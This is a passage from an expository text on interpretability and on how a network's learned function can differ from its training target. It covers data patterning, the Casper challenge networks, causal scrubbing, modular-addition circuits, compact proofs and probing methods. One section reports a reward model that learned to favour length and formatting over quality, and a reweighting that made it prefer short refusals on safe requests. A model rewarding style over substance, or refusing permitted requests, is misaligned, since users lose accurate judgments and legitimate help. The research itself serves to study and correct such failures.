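Real networks may not meet such conditions. *Almost Bayesian* (2025) points out that one earlier version of the argument works only if the loss rises quadratically in every direction around a solution. Neural networks usually have directions in which the loss hardly changes, which is why researchers use the LLC. *Noise Balance and Stationary Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) describes an exactly solvable case in which SGD ends up on a line in weight space that has zero probability under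 the Bayesian posterior.

That example shows that the *weights* SGD finds do not closely match those that are likely under the posterior. The *functions* could still match, because many different weights compute the same function. SGD could reach only a small fraction of those weights and still produce each function about as often as Bayesian inference would. Mingard measured the match between functions, which is also the match that matters for the choice between Equal-Count and Nested.

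### Changing the data to change the rule

If the explanation is right, changing the LLCs should change which rule models learn. The LLC depends on the training data, so Wang and Murfet looked for strings that would make one rule's solutions more tightly constrained than the other's. They call this approach patterning, which means choosing training data to produce a particular kind of generalisation.

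The method relies on susceptibilities. A string's susceptibility for a given solution measures how much the solution's LLC would change if the string had slightly more weight in the training data. If χ is the table of susceptibilities and dμ is the desired change in the LLCs, the smallest change to the data that should produce it is

dh = χ⁺ dμ

where χ⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of χ, the nearest thing to an inverse for a table that is not square. In the bracket task, this leads to a simple approximate rule. To favour Nested, increase the weight of strings whose susceptibility is higher for Equal-Count than for Nested. To favour Equal-Count, do the opposite.

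Wang and Murfet measured the susceptibilities of 1,024 training strings in 30 of Li and colleagues' models. They then compared the three models with the highest Nested scores and the three with the lowest. Two kinds of string stood out:

- "Almost nested" strings are properly nested except for two extra closing brackets at the end, as in `(())))`. Giving them more weight should raise the LLC of Nested.
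- "Almost equal" strings have totals that differ by two and tend to have more closing than opening brackets along the way, as in `))()`. Giving them more weight should raise the LLC of Equal-Count.

Both rules reject all of these strings, so adding them gives the model no evidence about which rule is correct. Patterning therefore differs from the usual remedy, which is to add labelled inputs on which the rules disagree.

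The researchers made two new training sets by replacing some of the original "no" examples with repeated copies of one kind of string. They then trained 100 models on each set and another 100 on the original data:

| Training data | Average Nested score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 31.0% | most models learned Equal-Count, some Nested |
| More "almost nested" strings | 0.4% | all 100 models learned Equal-Count |
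| More "almost equal" strings | 49.7% | more models learned Nested |

The average scores give only a rough estimate of the share of models that learned Nested, because some models score between 0% and 90%. If every model had scored either 0% or 90%, the averages would mean that about 34% of models learned Nested with the original data and 55% with more "almost equal" strings.

As planned, the "almost nested" strings substantially raised the LLC of models that had learned Nested and hardly affected that of models that had learned Equal-Count. The "almost equal" strings were meant to raise the LLC of the Equal-Count models, but they lowered it for all the models, and most for those that had learned Nested. This relative change still favoured Nested, and the models shifted in that direction, though not in the way the method had predicted. Wang and Murfet suggest that their changes to the data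 were too large for a calculation based on very small ones.

With the original data, identically configured models learned different rules depending only on the starting weights and the order of the examples. If each run drew a rule from the posterior, as the Bayesian assumption holds, a split of about two to one would mean that the rules' LLCs differed by only about 0.06, ignoring the smaller terms. Either the two rules have almost the same LLC, or individual runs do not follow the posterior odds. The experiments show that changing the LLCs can change the outcome, but they do not show that the formula gives the right proportions.

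### Patterning in larger models

Wang and Murfet also tried patterning on a language model with three million parameters. They targeted its induction heads, which help continue a sequence that has appeared earlier in the text. When they removed the training weight of the words most closely associated with these heads, the heads almost entirely failed to form. When they quadrupled that weight, the heads formed sooner, and the model often had three instead of one or two. Measuring the susceptibilities took about 500 times as much computation as training the model.

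In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) applied the method to a nine-billion-parameter reward model. A reward model scores responses, and developers use the scores to train chat models. It learns from pairs of responses in which one is marked as better. The better response is often the longer one, so a reward model can learn to reward length and elaborate formatting over quality.

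The researchers used susceptibilities to reweight about 74,500 training pairs. Their target was the model's loss on a benchmark that varies the style of correct and incorrect responses, not the LLC. Accuracy rose from 42.4% to 56.6% on pairs where the incorrect response was longer or more heavily formatted, but fell from 87.6% to 73.6% on pairs where the correct response had those features. Overall accuracy was almost unchanged, so the model relied less on style but was not better at judging responses in general.

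This intervention also went beyond reweighting by changing some labels, which the bracket experiment had not done. The calculation gave 5.3% of the pairs a negative weight, and the researchers swapped the labels of the better and worse responses in those pairs.

One side effect was that the reward model became much worse at preferring a full answer to a short refusal on safe requests that a model should answer. Its accuracy fell by 44 percentage points when the full answer was also longer or more heavily formatted. Wang and colleagues traced much of this drop to 2,112 training pairs in which the worse response was a short refusal. The method had reduced the weight of these pairs, apparently in part because the better response was so much longer. When the researchers restored the pairs' normal weight and retrained the model, the drop shrank to 13 points.

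## Recovering the function from weights and activations

Attention patterns helped predict which of two known rules a bracket-checking model followed. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out from a network's weights and activations which algorithm it runs, and therefore which function it computes. This is harder because they don't start with a short list of candidates.

Interpretability researchers usually pick the networks they explain, so their successes may come from unusually easy cases. To remove this choice, Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher at MIT, published two small trained networks in February 2023 and challenged others to find the secret function used to label each network's training data and the mechanism inside the network. Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn solved both, although Casper counts the second solution only "with an asterisk" in *Takeaways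 from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*.

### Detectors for a "1" and its inverse

The first network sorted images of handwritten digits into two classes and classified 95.58% of test images correctly. Casper supplied the images without their labels and added one image of a handwritten "1" as a hint.

Heimersheim and Hobbhahn began with a late layer of 200 neurons. Each image produces 200 activations there, which define a point in a 200-dimensional space. The points formed a V when plotted along the two directions in which they varied most. Class 0 images lay near the corner, and class 1 images lay along the two arms.

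To find out what the arms represented, the two researchers generated images that strongly activated each neuron. Some neurons responded to the shape of a "1", and others to its inverse, with light and dark swapped. The hint image lay at the far end of one arm, and its inverse lay in the direction of the other.

This suggested a rule based on similarity to the hint. Let xᵢ be the brightness of pixel i in an image and cᵢ its brightness in the hint, both from 0 to 1. The similarity score is

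s = Σ xᵢ(cᵢ − 0.5)

Images with a high score resemble the "1", and images with a low score resemble its inverse. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn's rule puts about 17,000 high-scoring and 14,000 low-scoring images in class 1, and the roughly 29,000 images with scores in between in class 0. The rule agreed with the network on 96.2% of images.

Casper's secret function used distance instead. It added up the differences in brightness between an image and the hint, then gave the label 1 if the total was small or large and 0 if it was medium. The two rules are almost the same. If every pixel in the hint is fully black or fully white, then

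Σ |xᵢ − cᵢ| = Σ cᵢ − 2s

The first term on the right is the same for every image, so a high similarity score always means a small distance. Only the grey pixels in the hint make the two rules differ.

The rule alone does not show how the network applies it. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn identified 48 neurons as detectors for the "1", 31 as detectors for its inverse and 121 as unused. Both kinds of detector push the answer towards class 1, so class 0 is the default. When they ablated the "1" detectors, the network's answers fell to chance on images that resembled a "1" and hardly changed on images that resembled the inverse. Ablating the inverse detectors had the same effects with the two kinds of image swapped.

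Heimersheim and Hobbhahn ablated each neuron by setting it to its lowest value in the data rather than to zero. The inverse detectors are normally below zero, so setting them to zero acted like a weak detection and moved almost every image into class 1.

Casper calls the result a clear win for mechanistic interpretability, but he regrets giving the hint, which let one person find the labelling function just by experimenting with the model. The detectors explain how the network computes that function, but nobody needed them to identify it.

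### A transformer that sorts pairs of numbers

The second network was a one-layer transformer that takes two whole numbers, x and y, from 0 to 112 and outputs 0 or 1. There are only 113² = 12,769 pairs, and Casper published a picture of all the correct labels beside the network's outputs, but kept the formula that generated the labels secret.

The network was right on 98.6% of all pairs, which leaves about 180 errors. It was right on 97.27% of the pairs held out from training, which were roughly half of the total. These figures are consistent with all the errors being on held-out pairs. The network's outputs alone are enough to show that the learned function differs from the labelling function.

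Heimersheim and Hobbhahn took the network apart in four steps:

1. They fixed the attention. Each head normally divides its attention differently for different pairs. When they replaced this with the head's average pattern, the network still gave the same answer on 92.9% of pairs.
2. With attention fixed, the activations after the attention layer are a sum of one contribution from x and one from y.
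3. Only two directions in these activations mattered much. Each acts as a filter, which a pair passes if its value in that direction is above a threshold.
4. The rest of the network combines the filters with a logical AND. It answers 1 only if the pair passes both.

With fixed attention, the network's answer is therefore approximately

1 if f₁(x) + g₁(y) > t₁ and f₂(x) + g₂(y) > t₂, and 0 otherwise

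Here f₁, g₁, f₂ and g₂ are lists with one value for each possible number. This account matches 97.9% of the fixed-attention network's answers and 91.5% of the original network's. When the researchers measured the two directions in the original network, with its attention intact, the match rose to 97.4%.

They found no equation behind the four lists. They concluded that the network had memorised its training labels in compressed form, using about 450 values, and answered other pairs by interpolating from nearby ones. On this view, nobody could read the labelling function from the weights because the network had never learned it.

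### The secret formula

Casper then published the formula. It calculates a score z, which starts at 0:

1. Add 3 if x² < 200√y.
2. Subtract 2 if y² < 600√x.
3. Round x^1.5 down, take the remainder after division by 8, subtract 5, and add the result.
4. If z is now below −3 and x + y < 133, add 5.5.
5. The label is 0 if z is negative and 1 otherwise.

For x = 30, the third step adds −1, because 30^1.5 is about 164.3 and 164 leaves a remainder of 4. If y = 20, then 200√y is about 894, which is less than x² = 900, so the first step adds nothing. The score is −2 − 1 = −3 and the label is 0. If y = 21, then 200√y is about 917, which is more than 900, so the first step adds 3 and the label is 1.

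Casper accepted the solution because it explained the network thoroughly, even though it did not answer the question he had asked. He takes the result as a counterexample to the hope that networks contain neat programs that can be found. He argues that if networks mostly interpolate, people should expect little from attempts to explain larger ones in full. Even an excellent account of a network's mechanism might then reveal little about the subject it was trained on.

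Heimersheim and Hobbhahn wanted to know what the network does, and they did not expect the labelling function to improve their predictions of its behaviour, so they did not see the result as a loss for interpretability. Their goal is the right one for detecting a gap between the training target and the learned function. If a network has not learned its training target, a correct analysis should not find the target inside it.

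Their expectation about prediction is harder to defend. The labelling function matches the network's answers on 98.6% of pairs, and the two filters match at most 97.4%. Judged by agreement alone, the labelling function describes the network better, even though the network supposedly did not learn it. The case for the filters therefore depends on evidence about the network's internals.

### A second account of the same network

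Finding filters of this kind does not show that the network lacks the formula's comparisons. The condition x² < 200√y is equivalent to 200√y − x² > 0, which compares the sum of a function of x and a function of y with a threshold. The other two comparisons have the same form, and the network's lists could be rough approximations of terms like −x².

Another researcher later argued that the number network does contain a coherent algorithm. For a fixed x, the correct labels follow one of six patterns as y increases: all 0, all 1, 0 then 1, 1 then 0, 0 then 1 then 0, or 1 then 0 then 1. A program could store the pattern for each x and the values of y at which the label changes. For x = 30, the pattern is "0 then 1" and the label changes between y = 20 and y = 21.

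The researcher found neurons that seemed to supply the parts of these patterns. Some pushed the output towards 0 for small y, others towards 0 or 1 for large y, and others towards 1 for every y. Four hand-picked neurons, with the other 1,020 in their layer set to zero, matched the full network on 98.7% of pairs. The network made no errors for values of x with a constant label, and most errors for those with two label changes. This fits an algorithm that produces the right pattern but places the changes imprecisely.

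The two accounts also differ on attention, which Heimersheim and Hobbhahn expected to be mostly noise. Fixing all eight heads to their average patterns gave the 92.9% agreement above, but leaving two free raised it to 98.9%. The second researcher suggests that these heads carry information about y.

To check the idea, the researcher set a transformer's weights by hand so that it followed the formula perfectly using a similar mechanism. This proves that the architecture can work this way, but the trained network may not, and the researcher was not sure that the account was even partly correct. The accounts may also be compatible, since a network could follow a pattern for each x and still interpolate to find where the label changes.

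### Causal scrubbing

An account can match a network's answers without describing how the network produces them. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* presents a stricter test, which Heimersheim and Hobbhahn applied to both networks. The analyst draws the proposed algorithm as a diagram and specifies which part of the network carries out each step. If the proposal is right, many activations should be interchangeable. Causal scrubbing swaps them all at once:

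1. Pick an input, start at the network's output and work backwards.
2. For each part with a proposed role, pick another input at random that gives the same result for that step of the algorithm. Use the activation from that input.
3. Do the same for the parts that feed into it, with a new random input for each.
4. For any part that the proposal treats as irrelevant, use the activation from a completely random input.
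5. Compute the output from this mixture. Repeat for many inputs and compare the average performance with the original network's.

Under the two-filter account, only two directions should matter in a list of 128 activations. If a pair passes filter 1 but fails filter 2, the value for filter 2 can come from any pair that also fails filter 2. The value for filter 1 can come from any pair, because failing one filter is enough to make the answer 0. The values for the other 126 directions can also come from any pair.

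| Swaps in the number network | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 98.6% |
| The 126 other directions | 97.1% |
| Also each filter's value, among pairs on the same side of its threshold | 94.1% |
| Every swap that the account allows | 94.1% |

A similar test on the image network left 93% to 94% of its answers unchanged.

Heimersheim and Hobbhahn call these results strong support, and random swaps would surely have hurt performance more if the account were badly wrong. But the swaps still raised the share of wrong answers from 1.4% to 5.9%, or from about 180 pairs to about 750. On several hundred pairs, the network relies on something that the account leaves out. Part of what is missing is probably how far a pair lies from each threshold, since performance drops by three points when the swaps preserve only which side of each threshold the pair is on.

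The 94.1% score also measures agreement with the correct labels, not with the original network's answers. So it does not show whether the account reproduces the network's 180 errors, the only pairs on which the learned function and the labelling function differ.

Redwood Research's own scores were often lower. On a scale where 100% means no loss of performance and 0% means the performance expected with shuffled labels, a detailed account of a bracket-checking transformer scored 72%. A simple account of induction heads scored 35%, and adding more pathways raised that score to 86%.

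Causal scrubbing can give a wrong account a perfect score, because it cannot distinguish two features that always coincide in the data. Both features permit exactly the same swaps. On the bracket models' training data, for example, an analyst who mistook a detector of equal numbers of opening and closing brackets for a detector of nesting would get the same score as one who identified it correctly.

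One of the developers of causal scrubbing later wrote that its negative results had led the team to abandon interpretability research. The developer believed that nobody had produced a very faithful explanation of any network beyond toy size. Another researcher replied that causal scrubbing had worked fairly well on toy models, and that the standard account of modular addition had held up when tested with it.

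### Modular addition

Modular addition means adding two numbers and taking the remainder after division by a fixed number p. Clock faces use p = 12, so five hours after 9 o'clock is 2 o'clock. Small transformers can learn to do this correctly for every pair of numbers, including pairs left out of training. The learned function is then the intended one, and the remaining question is which algorithm the network uses to compute it.

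Researchers have found two algorithms that networks learn for addition modulo p, called the "clock" and the "pizza". Both place the numbers around a circle. The number a gets the angle θₐ = 2πka/p, where k is a whole number called the frequency, and the network stores the angle's cosine and sine.

The clock algorithm adds the angles by multiplying these values:

cos(θₐ + θ_b) = cos θₐ cos θ_b − sin θₐ sin θ_b

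A similar formula gives the sine. The network then scores each possible answer c by cos(θₐ + θ_b − θ_c), which is highest when c is the correct remainder. It adds the scores from several frequencies, which widens the gap between the best answer and the others. Redwood Research reports that Neel Nanda and Tom Lieberum tested this account by ablation. Removing the frequencies the network supposedly used greatly increased its loss, while removing randomly chosen other frequencies had no effect.

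The pizza algorithm first averages the two points on the circle. On a clock face, the midpoint between 9 and 5 lies in the direction of 7, which is half of 14. Every pair whose sum leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 12 has its midpoint on the same line, which runs from 1 through the centre to 7. The network can therefore get the answer by finding which line the midpoint is on, and these lines divide the circle like cuts in a pizza.

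The midpoint of 4 and 10 is the centre itself, which lies on every such line and reveals nothing. The pizza score includes a factor for this:

|cos((θₐ − θ_b)/2)| × cos(θₐ + θ_b − θ_c)

The first factor is close to 0 when the two points are nearly opposite, so the network also needs other frequencies, at which the points are closer together. The clock score has no such factor, so the two algorithms can give the same answer for every pair but differ in how far that answer's score is above the others.

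Zhong and Andreas (2024), in *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, used two measurements to distinguish the clock algorithm from the pizza algorithm. "Distance irrelevance" is high if the correct answer's score does not depend on the difference between the inputs a and b, as in the clock. "Gradient symmetricity" is high if small changes to the embeddings of a and b affect the output in the same way, as in the pizza, which starts by adding the embeddings.

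Zhong and Andreas applied both measurements to a transformer whose middle layers they had left at their random starting weights. They trained only the embeddings, the layers that turn numbers into activations and activations into answers. The network still reached 100% accuracy on new pairs with p = 199, and its embeddings formed circles. Symmetricity and distance irrelevance were both 0.88, which Zhong and Andreas describe as consistent with the clock algorithm. The high distance irrelevance fits the clock, but the high symmetricity fits the pizza better, so the network may not follow either algorithm exactly.

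Their experiment also complicates the idea of reading an algorithm from the weights. Training had left the middle layers at their random initial values, so an analyst who inspected only those layers would find random numbers. The algorithm came from how the trained embeddings used those layers.

### Compact proofs

With p = 199 there are only 39,601 pairs, so running the network on all of them proves that its answers are correct. For larger sets of inputs, a mechanistic account can provide a shorter proof than checking every input. Jason Gross and colleagues introduced this approach, called compact proofs, in 2024.

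Suppose a transformer reads four numbers from 0 to 63 and should output the largest. There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. According to the proposed account, the network attends mostly to the largest number and copies it. With made-up figures, a proof could go as follows:

1. For every pair of different numbers, check that the larger one's attention score exceeds the smaller one's by at least 5. This takes 2,016 comparisons.
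2. Attention weights are proportional to e raised to the score. Even if the other three numbers are all smaller, the largest receives at least 1/(1 + 3e⁻⁵), or 98%, of the attention.
3. For each number, check that copying it with full attention puts it at least 10 points ahead of every other output. With 98% of the attention, the lead is at least 9.8.
4. Show that everything else in the network, including the remaining 2% of attention, can reduce this lead by at most 4 points.

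The correct answer then always wins by at least 5.8 points, and the proof covers all 16.8 million inputs.

If the fourth step gave a limit of 12 points instead, the proof would fail for some inputs even if the network answered all of them correctly. The analyst might still prove the result for lists in which the largest number is much larger than the rest, and so guarantee an accuracy of, say, 80%. In a compact proof, the analyst must assume the worst case for anything the proof does not explain, so a better account of the mechanism gives a higher guaranteed accuracy or a shorter proof.

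Such a proof applies to every input in the stated set, including rare inputs on which the candidate functions differ, whereas causal scrubbing averages over sampled swaps. But small unexplained effects add up quickly in deeper networks, until the proof guarantees almost nothing. The analyst also needs a precise definition of the correct answer.

### Many explanations of one network

A compact proof shows that an account is good enough to guarantee the answers, but a different account might guarantee them too. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) measured how common this is in networks small enough for them to list the possible explanations.

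One of these networks computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two bits is 1. It has two hidden layers of three neurons each. There are several ways to build XOR from simpler steps, such as "at least one bit is 1, but not both" or "the first bit is 1 and the second is not, or the reverse".

Méloux and colleagues looked for circuits, meaning parts of the network that still compute XOR correctly when the rest is removed, and found 85. They then counted the ways to interpret the neurons in each circuit as logical steps consistent with their activations. They found an average of 535.8 per circuit, or about 45,500 explanations in total.

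They also worked in the other direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and looking for places in the network that could carry out their steps. They tested these matches with interchange interventions, which copy activations between inputs, as Huang and colleagues did. Both algorithms passed perfectly, with a combined total of 159 different mappings from steps to places in the network.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number of interpretations, but selecting for simplicity did not narrow them to one.

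These explanations describe the same learned function on the tested inputs but different algorithms for computing it. Two of them could therefore predict different outputs for untested inputs. Méloux and colleagues note that a researcher may reasonably settle for any explanation that predicts and controls the network well.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) gives a more general result. An interchange intervention requires a map from the network's activations to the steps of the algorithm. Most researchers allow only linear maps, which combine activations by weighted sums. Sutter and colleagues prove that if the map can be arbitrarily complex, any network can match any algorithm perfectly under fairly mild assumptions.

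They confirmed this on language models with random weights. The task was to complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". Untrained models cannot do this, but flexible maps still achieved a perfect score on the interchange test, so the apparent algorithm came from the map rather than the model.

Allowing only linear maps avoids the problem but could miss information that a network stores nonlinearly, as some small recurrent networks do. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) accept that whether a network implements an algorithm depends on which maps one allows. They argue that the choice should depend on the explanation's purpose, especially predicting how the network generalises.

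The main example is a network that decides whether two pairs of objects show the same relation. It should answer yes if both pairs match or if neither does. Earlier work had found no group of neurons that represented "the first pair matches". The expected steps appeared after a rotation of the activations, which replaces individual neurons with weighted combinations of them. A rotation is too simple to compute the answer, so finding the steps this way is much better evidence than finding them only through a complex mapping.

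Geiger and colleagues also consider a network that follows an algorithm almost perfectly but gets one input wrong. Strictly speaking, it implements a slightly different algorithm that includes the exception. They suggest that the simpler algorithm may still explain more, because it lets the analyst call the exception an error. That is a reasonable way to explain most of a network's behaviour, but a description used to find where the learned function differs from the intended one has to include the exception.

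Evidence from larger models is mixed. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found that different-looking circuits for the same task were functionally interchangeable in language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. If that holds generally, much of the variety among circuits is superficial. But *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), which varied defensible analysis choices, found circuits that were not interchangeable. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports that alternative groups of neurons that suffice for an answer are common when a model's confidence is low and less common when it is high.

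### Matching claims to evidence

Several proposals from 2026 try to stop researchers from claiming more than their experiments support. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, sort the evidence into three levels, which they take from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Their example is a language model that refuses harmful requests:

| Evidence | What it supports | What it does not establish |
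|---|---|---|
| Association: activations in a layer predict whether the model refuses | Refusal can be read from that layer | The layer computes refusal |
| Intervention: replacing those activations changes how often it refuses | Changes there affect refusal under the tested conditions | This is the only mechanism, or it works the same way on new kinds of prompt |
| Counterfactual: on one prompt where the model complied, a particular change would have made it refuse | The change would have worked on that prompt | The change would work on other prompts |

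Probe results belong in the first row, and results from ablation and causal scrubbing in the second. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn's test of the number network is unusual because its swaps drew on every possible pair, so no new inputs remain to be tested. The test still does not show whether another account would pass equally well.

Joshi and colleagues consider most counterfactual claims unverifiable without carefully controlled data. With a fixed network, however, a researcher can rerun the same prompt with any chosen edit and observe the result. It is still hard to know whether the edit changed only the intended concept.

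Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that knowing that a part of a network matters is also different from knowing what it does. For example, briefly silencing one brain region in zebra finches disrupts their song at once, but after permanent damage to the same region the birds recover. The brief silencing had also disturbed other circuits downstream. They recommend working out in advance what a part's proposed role implies, including which quantities should stay the same.

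To apply this advice to the number network, we can copy the output of two attention heads on the pair (30, 21) into the network's processing of (30, 20). If the heads carry the value of y, the copy should tend to change the answer from 0 to 1. If they only add noise, it should have no such systematic effect.

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, propose judging every explanation on five counts:

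- whether the importance it assigns to each part matches the effect of intervening on that part
- how much of the behaviour it covers
- whether it stays the same under different random seeds, settings and wordings
- whether the parts it names are necessary, sufficient and specific to the behaviour
- whether it helps people to understand and predict the model

By one estimate, a circuit typically accounts for 60% to 80% of the variation in a behaviour, so even a well-tested explanation usually leaves a substantial part unexplained.

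For the last criterion, Barez and colleagues suggest asking people to predict a model's answers to new inputs, with and without the explanation. On the number network, the most informative inputs would be the 180 or so pairs it gets wrong. Someone who knew only the labelling function would mispredict all of them, so any correct predictions made with a mechanistic account would show what the account adds.

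## What a probe shows about the question a model answers

Working out the whole mechanism of even a small network takes a lot of effort. Training a probe to read one property, such as whether a sentence is true, is much easier.

Most probes are linear, like the ones that read the force from the orbit models. For a yes-or-no property, the probe adds up the weighted activations and turns the total into a probability:

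p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here h is the list of activations, w is the list of weights and b is a constant. Training adjusts w and b until the probabilities match the labels.

Suppose a layer has two activations, and training the probe gives w = (2, −1) and b = −3. For an input with activations (3, 1), the total is 6 − 1 − 3 = 2, and the probability is σ(2) = 0.88. For an input with activations (1, 1), the total is −2 and the probability is 0.12. Real layers have hundreds or thousands of activations, but the calculation is the same.

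If such a probe does well on new examples, an analyst might make any of three claims:

1. The property is decodable, meaning that the activations contain enough information to predict it.
2. The model uses the property, so changing that information would change the model's answers.
3. The model's answer is the property. For example, a model that labels statements "true" or "false" reports whether they are true, and not whether people tend to write them.

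A language model might use a word's part of speech to predict the next word, but its answer is a word, not a part of speech. A model can therefore use a property without giving that property as its answer. A probe's accuracy is direct evidence only that the model's activations encode the property, and even that evidence needs a check.

### Control tasks

A powerful probe can learn a task by itself. The activations for a word usually identify the word, so a probe for parts of speech could memorise that "table" is a noun and "the" is an article.

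Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can memorise. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared, and trained the same kind of probe to predict these tags. They call the difference between the probe's accuracy on the real tags and on the random ones its selectivity. These are some of their results for ELMo, a language model from 2018:

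| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The largest probe beats the linear one by 0.1 points on the real tags but by 21.6 points on the random ones, so its high accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo than the linear probe's.

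The control can also change which layer looks better. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to identify each word, which helps a probe that memorises.

However, selectivity depends on the activations as well as the probe, so a low score is not always due to the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on random tags dropped substantially when the probes used activations from an untrained model instead of a trained one. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is too unlike real language, since a lookup table of the training words solves it almost as well as any method can.

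### Properties that the task never needed

A probe can decode a property even if learning it did not help the model with its training task. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained recurrent networks on the sentence pairs in the language inference data set MNLI whose main verbs are both in the past tense. Since tense never varied, it could not help a network choose between entailment, contradiction and neutral.

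They then trained probes to tell past from present tense in other sentences, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. For one type of network, the probe was right 82.8% of the time, compared with 82.9% for the same type of network trained on an equally large sample with mixed tenses.

Most of this information came from the word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words at the network's input, which had been taken from an earlier system. When the network started from random embeddings instead, the two figures fell to 63.1% and 63.8%, still above chance and still almost equal.

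A simpler experiment used strings of letters instead of natural language. The networks had to decide whether two strings began with the same letter, a or b. Half of the strings also contained a c at a random later position, which was irrelevant to the answer. A probe could still detect whether a string contained a c at well above chance, although less reliably in networks with fewer units.

### Erasing a property

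To find out whether a model uses a property, researchers can remove it from the activations and see whether the answers change. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this with BERT. The basic step removes the part of the activations that lies along the probe's weights:

h′ = h − (w · h / w · w) w

In the example above, w · w = 5. The activations (3, 1) have w · h = 5, so they become (1, 2). The activations (1, 1) have w · h = 1, so they become (0.6, 1.2). Both results have w · h′ = 0, so the probe gives the same output for both inputs.

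Other directions may still carry the property. Elazar and colleagues therefore trained a new probe on what was left, removed its direction too, and repeated this until no linear probe did noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. BERT then had to predict words from its altered final activations:

| Property | Probe accuracy | Words right after erasing the property | Words right after removing random directions |
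|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 types) | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Part of speech (45 types) | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Whether a word starts a phrase | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly before any information was erased. Erasing information about where phrases start did not lower its accuracy, even though a probe could easily detect that information. Elazar and colleagues suggest that earlier layers may already have finished using it.

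In that test, the words to predict were visible in the input. With those words hidden, BERT's accuracy was 57.7%. Erasing information about where phrases end lowered it to 56.2%, while removing random directions instead lowered it only to 57.3%. Phrase boundaries therefore seem to matter slightly when BERT has to guess a missing word.

The erasing method can also do too much damage. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment and had to remove 765 directions from BERT's 768-dimensional activations to erase the 45 parts of speech. Accuracy fell to 14.6%, but removing 765 random directions lowered it to 4.9%. The original method failed this control for two of the three properties they tested.

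A more precise method removes only one direction for each label, which runs from the average activations of all other words to the average for words with that label. Erasing the 45 parts of speech this way lowered BERT's accuracy to 65.4%, while removing 45 random directions left it at 93.9%. BERT uses the property, but erasing it lowers accuracy by about 29 percentage points, not the 80 that the cruder method suggested.

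### Swapping activations

Erasing a property can show that it matters, but not that the model uses it as the analyst assumes. The sign-matching heads in the bracket models mattered, but they worked against the same rule whose presence they predicted. Swapping activations between inputs is a more specific test because the analyst can say in advance what the new answer should be.

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) gives a small example of a network that should answer "true" only if both inputs are true. When the first input is false and the second is true, the network's two internal values are −0.34 and 0.94, and it outputs −1.2, meaning "false". If the first internal value represents the first input, replacing it with a value that stands for "true" should change the answer. Setting it to 1.34 raises the output to 0.48,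 meaning "true".

In a large network, the analyst first has to find which combination of activations carries the property. Sutter and colleagues showed that an analyst using a flexible enough map will find one even in an untrained network. They also found that simpler maps became enough as a language model's training progressed.

Like causal scrubbing, such swaps cannot distinguish between two properties that always occur together. If most people believe all the true statements in a test and none of the false ones, the swapped activations could encode either whether a statement is true or whether most people believe it. Testing the third claim requires true statements that most people don't believe, or false ones that they do.

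### Looking for truth without labels

A probe is a trained model, so it can learn a proxy for its intended target, just as the network it reads can. If an analyst labels 1,000 statements as true or false, a probe trained on those labels could learn to predict what the analyst believes instead of what is true. The two differ only on statements the analyst is wrong about, and there the labels match the analyst's beliefs, not the truth.

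Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to avoid labels altogether. Their method, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), relies on the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true. It has four steps:

1. Write each yes-or-no question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No".
2. Run the language model on both versions and record the activations.
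3. Subtract the average "Yes" activations from every "Yes" version, and do the same for "No". This stops the probe from simply detecting the last word.
4. Train a linear probe to give each version a probability of being true, p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No".

The training minimises the average of this loss over all the questions:

loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is small if the two probabilities add up to 1, and the second is small if at least one of them is close to 0.

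| p⁺ | p⁻ | First term | Second term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A probe could reach zero loss by always answering 0.5 if the loss lacked the second term, or by always answering 0 if it lacked the first. The last two rows show that the loss does not determine which answer is the true one. Burns and colleagues chose whichever reading gave the higher accuracy on the test data, so their evaluation used labels at this step. They also describe a way to avoid using labels here in principle.

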